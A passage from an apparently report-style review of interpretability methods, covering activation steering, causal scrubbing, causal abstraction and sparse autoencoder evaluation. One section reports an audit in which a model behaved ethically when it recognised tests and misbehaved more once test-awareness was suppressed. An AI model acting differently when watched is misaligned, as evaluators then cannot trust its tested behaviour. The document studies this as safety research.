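The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the supervised methods had labelled examples of each concept while the plain SAE method had only the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor scores. Prompting also has an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

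### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. People usually label a latent by the text that activates it, but steering with a latent that activates on a word may not make the model write about that word. In one example, weak steering with a latent that activated on "primary" had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a latent whose direction favoured "hair" in the output produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

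Their output score measures this effect directly. They find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most, then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent. The score is high if the best-ranked of those tokens becomes much more probable. Computing the score takes one run of the model and about six seconds per latent.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares the filtered latents with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The filtered averages are 1.9 times those of their own unfiltered run at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31.

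They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge. Their arithmetic may also have contributed, because they averaged each rating over a concept's responses before taking the harmonic mean, which can't lower the result and often raises it. Two responses rated (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) each score zero, but their average ratings of (1, 2, 1) give 1.2. This makes comparisons with AxBench's other methods doubtful, though not the comparison between filtered and unfiltered latents. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose latent failed the test, so it doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts.

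Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result. Adding the output score helped only modestly, so much of the original failure probably came from bad labels. They tested only well-matched latents for fairly common topics, and prompting still did better.

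Research on selecting latents for steering continued in 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best method, partly because one concept can be split among several latents. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that needed a steering strength above the largest tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. These results soften AxBench's negative conclusion about sparse autoencoders, but none shows them steering as well as prompting does.

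### Steering a model that suspects a test

AxBench tested steering on things that a user can easily request in words. It is much harder to persuade a suspicious model in words that it isn't taking a test. In August 2025 Christopher Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, said in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he had no success story in AI safety to point to. A few weeks later Anthropic published a possible one in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

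According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

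*Tim Hua's Shortform* gives an example of such a pair, in which one prompt introduces the scenario as fiction and the other as real. Hua adds that steering made the model mention tests less often but only sometimes increased misaligned responses. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise reports an increase "in some cases". The effect behind the 8% figure therefore varied between tests.

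It is also unclear what the vector removed. It may have one part for "this is a test" and another for "this is misconduct, which I should avoid". Subtracting it would then weaken both, and the model might misbehave more even if it still suspected a test. This is plausible because the representations that strengthened during training included ones for suspicious content and for AI safety, as Transformer reports. Suppressing those could make a model less careful in general.

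A vector from one pair of prompts can have this problem because it contains everything that differs between the two, with no other pairs to average out accidental differences. But a pair that differs only in the words "fiction" and "real" has little obvious connection with misconduct. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether any disturbance has the same effect, but it would not settle the matter, since a random vector is unlikely to carry much about misconduct. Google DeepMind's team says that telling reduced awareness from side effects of the intervention is a core difficulty. Researchers could deliberately train a model to behave differently in tests, as Hua was doing, so that they know what successful steering should reveal.

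Unreliability on individual inputs matters less in an audit than in a deployed product, because an auditor who wants to know whether good behaviour depends on the model suspecting a test can learn something even if the vector works on only some inputs. But the 8% is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because it depends on the vector and its strength. Models have continued to suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

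### Limits found late

Researchers still use steering, and Google DeepMind's team recommend it among the first methods to try, so it is not a dead end. But the evidence counts against expecting one vector to control any behaviour on every input.

Researchers could have learned this sooner. Tan and colleagues published seven months after Rimsky and colleagues introduced their recipe, but the decisive test only required checking inputs one by one, with a model and kinds of dataset that were already available. Rimsky and colleagues had compared their vectors with system prompts and fine-tuning in 2023, but only for a few kinds of behaviour. No comparison covered hundreds of concepts until AxBench in January 2025, about 17 months after Turner and colleagues described steering by adding activations. Money was hardly the obstacle, since each synthetic example in AxBench cost less than a hundredth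 of a cent. The comparison with sparse autoencoders did have to wait until they were trained, and the ones AxBench used became public only at the end of July 2024. But researchers could have compared a difference of means with written instructions on that scale without them.

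## Causal scrubbing and why few researchers took it up

It is harder to judge how good an explanation of a model is than to check whether a steering vector changed the model's answer. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the name-completion circuit came from a test they designed for that circuit, and other teams designed their own. In December 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published a general test in *Causal Scrubbing*. Any explanation of a model implies that some activations are interchangeable, so the test swaps as many of them as the explanation permits, all at once, and measures how well the model still performs.

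Redwood tried the test on its own explanations, was disappointed, and gave up interpretability a few months later. Few other researchers adopted it.

### Turning an explanation into an experiment

The researcher first writes the explanation as two graphs and a map between them. In the graph of the model, each node is a calculation, such as an attention head, and each arrow runs from one calculation to another that uses its result. The second graph is the interpretation, which is usually much smaller and has nodes that compute things a person can understand. The map assigns each node of the interpretation to a node of the model. Model nodes without a counterpart are unimportant, according to the explanation.

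*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood's longer write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, uses a model that takes three numbers and answers true or false. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D answers "true" if at least one check succeeds. Component C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters.

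Suppose we test the model on (5, 6, 7). The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. If the hypothesis is right, only D's answer matters. The algorithm therefore picks a random input from the dataset for which the answer is also "true", say (8, 0, 4), and sets out to rebuild D's activation for that input.
2. D needs an activation from A. Since 8 is above 3, any input whose first number is above 3 will do, say (4, 9, 1).
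3. D also needs an activation from B. Since 0 is not above 3, the algorithm picks an input whose second number isn't either, say (1, 2, 9).
4. C is unimportant, so its activation can come from any input at all.
5. Inside A, only the first number matters, so the other two come from another random input. The algorithm does the same inside B for the first and third numbers.

D now combines A's response to 4, B's response to 2 and C's response to something unrelated. If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers "true", although the calculation used none of the original three numbers. The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are.

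Redwood takes the replacement activations from other inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages. An average may be a value the component never produces, and it removes variation the model may need. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that normally uses components M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback, so M2 looks irrelevant. If M2 instead gets its activation from another input, it stays on but carries the wrong information, and performance drops.

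The final score compares three losses:

share recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − original loss)

The randomised loss comes from shuffling the correct answers, so that the model's outputs are unrelated to them. If the original loss is 1.0, the randomised loss 3.0 and the scrubbed loss 1.5, the score is (3.0 − 1.5)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 75%. Chan and colleagues warn that the score isn't very meaningful as a fraction, since it can exceed 100% or be negative.

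### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's first case was a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. A string is balanced if it has as many closing as opening parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. Redwood had already studied the model by hand and believed that two attention heads check whether the counts match and whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, and that a third detects parentheses that close too early.

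This explanation scored 93%. A version without the check on the first parenthesis had scored 88%, and that score alone would hardly have suggested that something was missing. The score fell as Redwood Research made the explanation more detailed. Also specifying how the first two heads get their information gave 88%, specifying this for the third head instead gave 84%, and doing both gave 72%. The last version combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so errors in the explanation have many chances to add up.

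A score of 72% is worse than a model could get by ignoring the string. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, or about 87% on Redwood's scale.

Redwood's researchers later said that they should have reported this comparison. They still thought the result meaningful, because the scrubbed model stays as confident as the original, and confident mistakes raise this kind of loss sharply. The accuracy figures partly support them. Although the scrubbed model had a higher loss than a baseline that ignores the string, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

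### Induction heads

The second case was a better-known explanation, based on induction heads. These are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "urs" and makes "ley" more likely.

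In the standard account, induction takes two steps. A head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "ley" also stores the fact that "urs" came before it. The induction head then forms a query from the current token, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from the position that matches. The query and the value should come directly from the tokens, and the key from the information the earlier head copied.

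In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's team tested this on a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. On text where induction is often useful, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 gap. The first three columns come from restricting one input of the induction heads at a time, and the last from restricting all three together.

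| What the induction heads may use | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the typical effect of all first-layer heads on the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
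| As in the third row, but three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account recovered only about a third of the gap. Its weakest part was the query, because where the heads attend depends on more than the current token. They seem to respond more strongly when two or three tokens in a row match. The team preferred the last row to the one above it, despite its lower score, because it gives more detail about what the first-layer heads do.

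The 35% score surprised specialists less than one might expect. Earlier work had mentioned matching on several tokens, and when Redwood asked some of the original induction-head researchers to guess the score, their answers were roughly right. They apparently knew that the simple explanation was incomplete, but nobody had published a measure of how much it left out. Even the hypothesis that scored 86% mostly describes which paths and positions matter, and Redwood's team say it is neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a human.

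### From 87% to 50% to 22%

Variengien, who had helped find the name-completion circuit, applied causal scrubbing to it while working at Redwood. When the MLPs were left as black boxes, the circuit kept 50% of the full model's gap in score between the two names. When only direct connections between heads could carry information inside the circuit, it kept 22%. Results varied so much between sentences that the standard deviation was larger than the mean in both experiments.

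The 87% in the original paper measured nearly the same thing as the new scores, and Variengien suggests two reasons for the difference. Causal scrubbing replaces an activation with one from another sentence, which did more damage here than replacing it with an average, as the original test did. The original test also preserved heads, so one head in the circuit could receive information from another by a route missing from the published diagram. Causal scrubbing closes those routes because it preserves paths instead. Variengien became less confident in the explanation but did not think the new scores were low enough to seriously question the paper's claims.

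Miller, Chughtai and Saunders later found the same sensitivity more generally in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Faithfulness scores can change a lot with seemingly minor choices about how to remove the rest of the model. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. A figure such as 87% means little unless we know what replaced the missing parts and whether the test kept whole components or only the connections between them. The choice of sentences matters too, since an average over sentences the model mostly gets right hides how few of its mistakes the circuit reproduces.

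### False explanations with perfect scores

Besides giving a low score to a partly right explanation, causal scrubbing can give a false one a score of 100%. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on each of two inputs, and scrubbing changes these losses to 0.5 and 1.5. The mean loss is still 1, so the explanation scores 100% even though scrubbing changed the loss on both inputs.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this "cancellation" and constructs a case with a known answer. A model receives a list of numbers that always ends in 1 or −1 and should output their sum. It adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number.

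To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the last number with one from a random list. Half the time, the new number matches the old one and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1, which lowers the output by 2 and happens to correct the model's mistake, so the error is 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average error is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2, the same as before. The randomised error is 6, so the score is (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100%.

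This cancellation can happen only where a model makes mistakes, because scrubbing cannot improve a perfect answer. The parenthesis checker is right on nearly every string, but language models never predict text perfectly. Checking inputs one by one would reveal the cancellation, since the error in the example changes by 2 on half of them. Redwood had started to look at individual losses by the time *Practical Pitfalls* appeared. Its reason for preferring the average was that an explanation of why a model does well shouldn't have to account for any random noise in the model's behaviour.

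A hypothesis can also score too well because it leaves something out. The name-completion circuit includes heads that make the right answer less likely. If a hypothesis omits these heads, scrubbing disables them, and the model may perform better than the rest of the hypothesis warrants. Redwood hoped to deal with these cases by letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the result most. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later described the similar idea of judging a hypothesis by the most damaging set of swaps it permits.

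A vaguer hypothesis also passes more easily. If a single node of the interpretation stands for "sorts the list", causal scrubbing doesn't test which sorting algorithm the model uses. To test that, the researcher has to spell out the algorithm's steps as separate nodes.

The score did behave sensibly in ordinary cases. *Practical Pitfalls* also tested 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program adds four digits. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had essentially no loss, and the loss grew as more steps were wrong.

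### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues, who introduced distributed alignment search, had been developing a similar approach called causal abstraction since 2020. They also match a small, understandable graph to parts of a network, but they intervene on both and compare the results. For example, they might run the model with components A, B and D on (5, 0, 7) but give A the activation it has on (1, 6, 2). In the interpretation, both checks now fail, so the answer changes from "true" to "false". The researchers then see whether the model's answer changes too.

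Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because it makes only swaps that should not change the output. It also never compares the model's output with the interpretation's, so it can miss a false hypothesis when errors cancel out. In another example from *Practical Pitfalls*, a model receives two bits and returns the first, while the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The task is XOR, so the model is right half the time. Scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, and the model is still right half the time. Comparing outputs on the input 01 exposes the false hypothesis, because the model returns 0 and the interpretation returns 1.

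*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) covers these two methods and a third, and shows that each accepts some hypotheses that others reject, so causal abstraction isn't simply the stricter test. One difference is that causal scrubbing can give the same component a different input for each path that leads out of it, which causal abstraction does not do.

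When a reader suggested that Redwood had partly rediscovered Geiger's work, a member of the team replied that they knew the work well and considered their method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite Geiger. Causal abstraction has stayed in use longer than causal scrubbing. Geiger's group extended the theory to cover causal scrubbing, activation patching and several other methods, and researchers were still testing and modifying distributed alignment search in 2026.

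### Redwood's verdict on its own work

Redwood's team began to see how incomplete their explanations were around November 2022, when they started the scrubbing experiments. The experiments exposed the problem quickly, but deciding what the results meant took longer. A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he could interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he admitted. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%, but the actual scores might mean that the explanations were good enough for safety work or that they were nearly useless.

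In a review posted under Redwood Research's article at least a year after it appeared, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he thought the work had mainly produced negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later. He was glad Redwood had left and wished it had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He doubted that anyone had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

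By the definition used in this report, Redwood's search for faithful explanations was a dead end, because the team gave it up when it did not work. Causal scrubbing differs because it was meant to test how good explanations were, and Redwood trusted the results enough to act on them.

Shlegeris thought the results had little influence on anyone else. He wrote that the method was "moderately annoying" to implement, and that people had little incentive to get it working because it made their explanations look bad. He also thought interpretability researchers didn't much care about checking whether their explanations were faithful, and that Redwood had failed to persuade many of them that a poor score revealed a serious fault.

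One researcher objected in a reply that the method had been of some use. The researcher had written a version by hand to check explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles, and Jenner was still working on a closely related research agenda. But the researcher agreed that people avoided the method partly because it tended to return low scores. Apart from Jenner's agenda, which was research on methods, all the uses named in the reply involved toy or very small models.

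### Bad explanations, a strict test or an awkward tool

The tool was awkward to use. Redwood didn't release its code at first, and Shlegeris advised people to write their own because Redwood's software would probably be more trouble than it was worth. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, since the algorithm follows every path separately. Yet one reader built a limited version over a weekend. Redwood later released its code and teaching materials, and it had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers for a programme that applied such methods. Such inconvenience might put off a casual user, but researchers in the field would have got past it if they had badly wanted the results.

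It is harder to decide whether the explanations were poor or the test too strict. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, welcomed the method in 2022 but worried that its standard for a circuit was too strict. Shlegeris replied, in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, that the test only derives a prediction from the researcher's own hypothesis. If the hypothesis permits a swap and the swap ruins the model's performance, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

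This seems logically right, but "something is wrong" covers both a bad explanation and a good one that is slightly imprecise. Redwood acknowledged that it was inconsistent to allow swaps only between inputs that match exactly according to the hypothesis while being willing to accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. The exact-match rule works poorly for hypotheses about continuous quantities, such as the share of parentheses that are open, because few inputs match exactly. And when a single run combines activations from dozens of inputs, part of the drop in performance may come from combinations the model would never encounter. Chan and colleagues wanted to preserve some of the usual correlations between inputs but weren't sure which ones mattered.

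Scores were good for modular arithmetic, mixed for the parenthesis checker, and poor for the standard account of induction and for GPT-2's name-completion circuit. The good scores for modular arithmetic count against the idea that nothing could pass the test. But we can't tell from the scores why the other results were worse, because scores would fall as models become more complicated whether the explanations got worse or small errors had more places to do damage.

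The induction result gives somewhat more support to Shlegeris. The low score there pointed to particular things that the model uses and the standard account omitted. Adding them raised the score from 35% to 86% under the same rules, and a more lenient test would have hidden the omissions. But this was a two-layer model, and no comparable series of repairs showed what was missing from the account of the name-completion circuit.

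How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the public dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the sceptical side argued that existing explanations accounted for too little of models' performance to be close to useful. One reader answered that most researchers in the field didn't think they needed to explain nearly all of it. If they are right, a score of 50% may be good enough for some purposes, but the unexplained half is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to rule out hidden deception.

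Shlegeris proposed using the score to find explanations but judging them by whether they help with something else, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms that give the same answer. This would have given outsiders a reason to care whether an explanation scored 50% or 90%. Without such a test, people who doubted the standard could dismiss a low score, while those who accepted it mostly learned that their work looked worse. Distributed alignment search had less of this problem because it searches for a good match between a network and a hypothesis, so its users can get a positive result. This may partly explain why it spread and causal scrubbing did not.

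## How sparse autoencoders work and what their usual measurements miss

Causal scrubbing and distributed alignment search both require someone to guess first which variables a network computes. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would remove this step by listing a network's features automatically, without labeled data. But nobody has a correct list of features for a real language model, so researchers had to judge SAEs by indirect measurements. An SAE can do well on each of these measurements without finding the features the network uses.

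### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, one layer of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, could represent at most 768 features, which seems far too few. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These features interfere with one another, because an activation that extends along one feature's direction also extends slightly along others. The interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. Superposition would also explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things.

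Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was "very unclear" which of their results would carry over to real networks.

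They also described three possible responses to superposition. Developers could build models without it, perhaps by keeping few neurons active at a time. They could apply dictionary learning to an existing model, which means looking for a large set of directions such that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. Or they could combine the two.

Thirteen months later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported that the group at Anthropic had explored all three. The group had spent a lot of time on models without superposition, which would have been the easiest to analyse, before a counterexample persuaded them that the approach could not work. Suppose that each text contains one of four equally likely features, A to D, which determines the next token, and that the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model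 is right about A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. The group found the same when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time.

The problem with standard dictionary learning was overfitting. Bricken and colleagues settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a weaker form of dictionary learning that can handle billions of activations. They also saw its weakness as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the model can't access. An SAE resembles one of the model's MLP layers and should be about as powerful.

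### Training a dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a longer list of latent activations *f*, and a decoder, which turns *f* back into an approximation *x̂*:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

*E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

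‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a chosen strength λ. Each direction must have length one. Otherwise training could halve every latent activation and double every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and three latents have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, and *b* and *c* are zero. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Latent activations of (3, 1, 1) would also give (2, 0), because equal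 amounts of the three directions cancel out, but the loss would be 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the description with one active latent.

This SAE works only if features are sparse. When the first two features are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), which is half the original activation.

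The penalty also makes SAEs consistently underestimate how strongly features are present, a fault researchers call shrinkage. For example, on the activation (2, 0), lowering the first latent from 2 to 1.95 adds a reconstruction error of 0.0025 but cuts the penalty from 0.2 to 0.195, so the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1975.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron did anything similar. To check whether the model used this latent, the researchers switched it off, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic script.

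This is good evidence about one latent, but the researchers had picked it because it was easy to check. They also looked for a single measure of how well an SAE worked overall, and found none satisfactory. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, measured reconstruction error and how often latents were active, and tested the method on toy data with known features.

### Good reconstructions without the right features

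Researchers usually report reconstruction error as explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average activation. Another common measurement, loss recovered, uses the model itself. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, see how much the model's loss rises, and compare this with the rise when they replace the activations with zeros:

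loss recovered = 1 − (rise with reconstructions / rise with zeros)

If the model's loss is normally 3.0, but 3.2 with the SAE's reconstructions and 9.0 with the layer set to zero, the SAE recovers 97% of the difference between 9.0 and 3.0. The comparison is generous because setting a whole layer to zero can do enormous damage, so even a flawed reconstruction can score well.

Neither reconstruction quality nor sparsity depends on having the right directions. A dictionary with two latents for each number in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative, would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything. About half its latents would be active on every input, so researchers also report L0, the average number of latents active on each input. It seemed reasonable to assume that an SAE had to find the true features to reconstruct activations well from a few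 latents.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

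When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one type found only 3.

The other test was more realistic, with some features appearing in about one activation in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. They found the most common ones and missed nearly all the rest. This is largely because, in data of this kind, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing the rare features therefore adds very little to an SAE's reconstruction error. That is a problem for someone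 looking for signs of deception, which may be rare in ordinary text.

The features in these tests were independent, unlike those of a real network. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. They also ran the four types on a published benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its average similarity to them was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active latents. The others scored between 0.31 and 0.50, even though they explained 77–89% of the variance.

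### How sparsity hides a feature

A low L0 can be a sign that something has gone wrong. The word "short" starts with S, so the feature "short" never appears without the more general feature "starts with S". Suppose their directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1. With one latent for each feature, the penalty on "short" is 2λ. A single latent halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore produces a "short" latent that also includes the "starts with S" direction, and a "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short". Reconstruction is still perfect and L0 is lower, but anyone who uses the general latent to find words starting with S will miss "short".

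Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In a toy experiment with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they appeared independently. When one feature appeared only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the latent for the more specific one, as the calculation predicts.

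They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. They tested first letters because the right answer is always known. In one layer-3 dictionary, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. It stayed off for "short", although the model could spell the word, and latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", came on instead. The "starts with S" component of latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so its total contribution was similar. Switching off latent 1085 had a large effect on the model's choice of first letter, but the effect vanished if they had already removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

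Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and one other latent clearly takes over.

A hint of this appeared in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues noticed that their Arabic latent did not activate on some instances of the prefix "al-" and that another latent specific to Arabic script activated on exactly those instances. They treated such gaps as a sign that several latents together represented one concept. This division is harmless if researchers know which latents to combine. For deception, however, they would need to find every specific latent that had absorbed part of the general one, without knowing in advance which situations those latents cover.

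### Interpretability scores on untrained networks

Researchers can't interpret tens of thousands of latents by hand, so they have another language model describe each one from texts that activate it. They then test the description by having a model predict from it where the latent is active. The better the predictions, the higher the latent's automatic interpretability score. An absorbed feature hardly affects this score, because few of the randomly chosen test texts contain the words on which the latent fails.

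A high score shows that someone can describe when a latent is active, but not that the network learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, a second did the same but kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and a third used the model as it was before training. The control was the trained model, with each token given a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that the input had no consistent meaning.

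They scored 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also more similar between trained and random networks than between either of them and the control. Loss recovered does not allow this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly even with its original activations.

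The likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time. An SAE can find a latent for that word, and "active on this word" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. Latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks responded to only one or a few at every depth.

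So SAEs did find something different in trained networks, but the scores did not show it. Heap and colleagues specify that their result concerns the measurements. The preprint's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, emphasized the method, while the version they presented at ICLR in 2026 emphasizes the metrics. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

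Bricken and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among the small Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The early check was sound, but its result did not hold at the model sizes people later cared about.

### Dictionaries with random directions

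Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random directions, so it could learn only when to use them. The second had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the directions and the thresholds at which latents become active. The third could change its directions, but had to keep each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

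They tested how well the single best latent could separate two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, where guessing scores 0.5. They also used latents to edit facts. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French, and the score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second. These are the results for one common type of SAE with about 160 active latents:

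| Dictionary | Explained variance | Best single latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The automatic interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose directions stayed near their starting point. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

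Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best restricted version for each measurement, and no single version comes close to trained SAEs on all of them. Across all the models and layers they tested, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better classification in 21 and better editing in 20.

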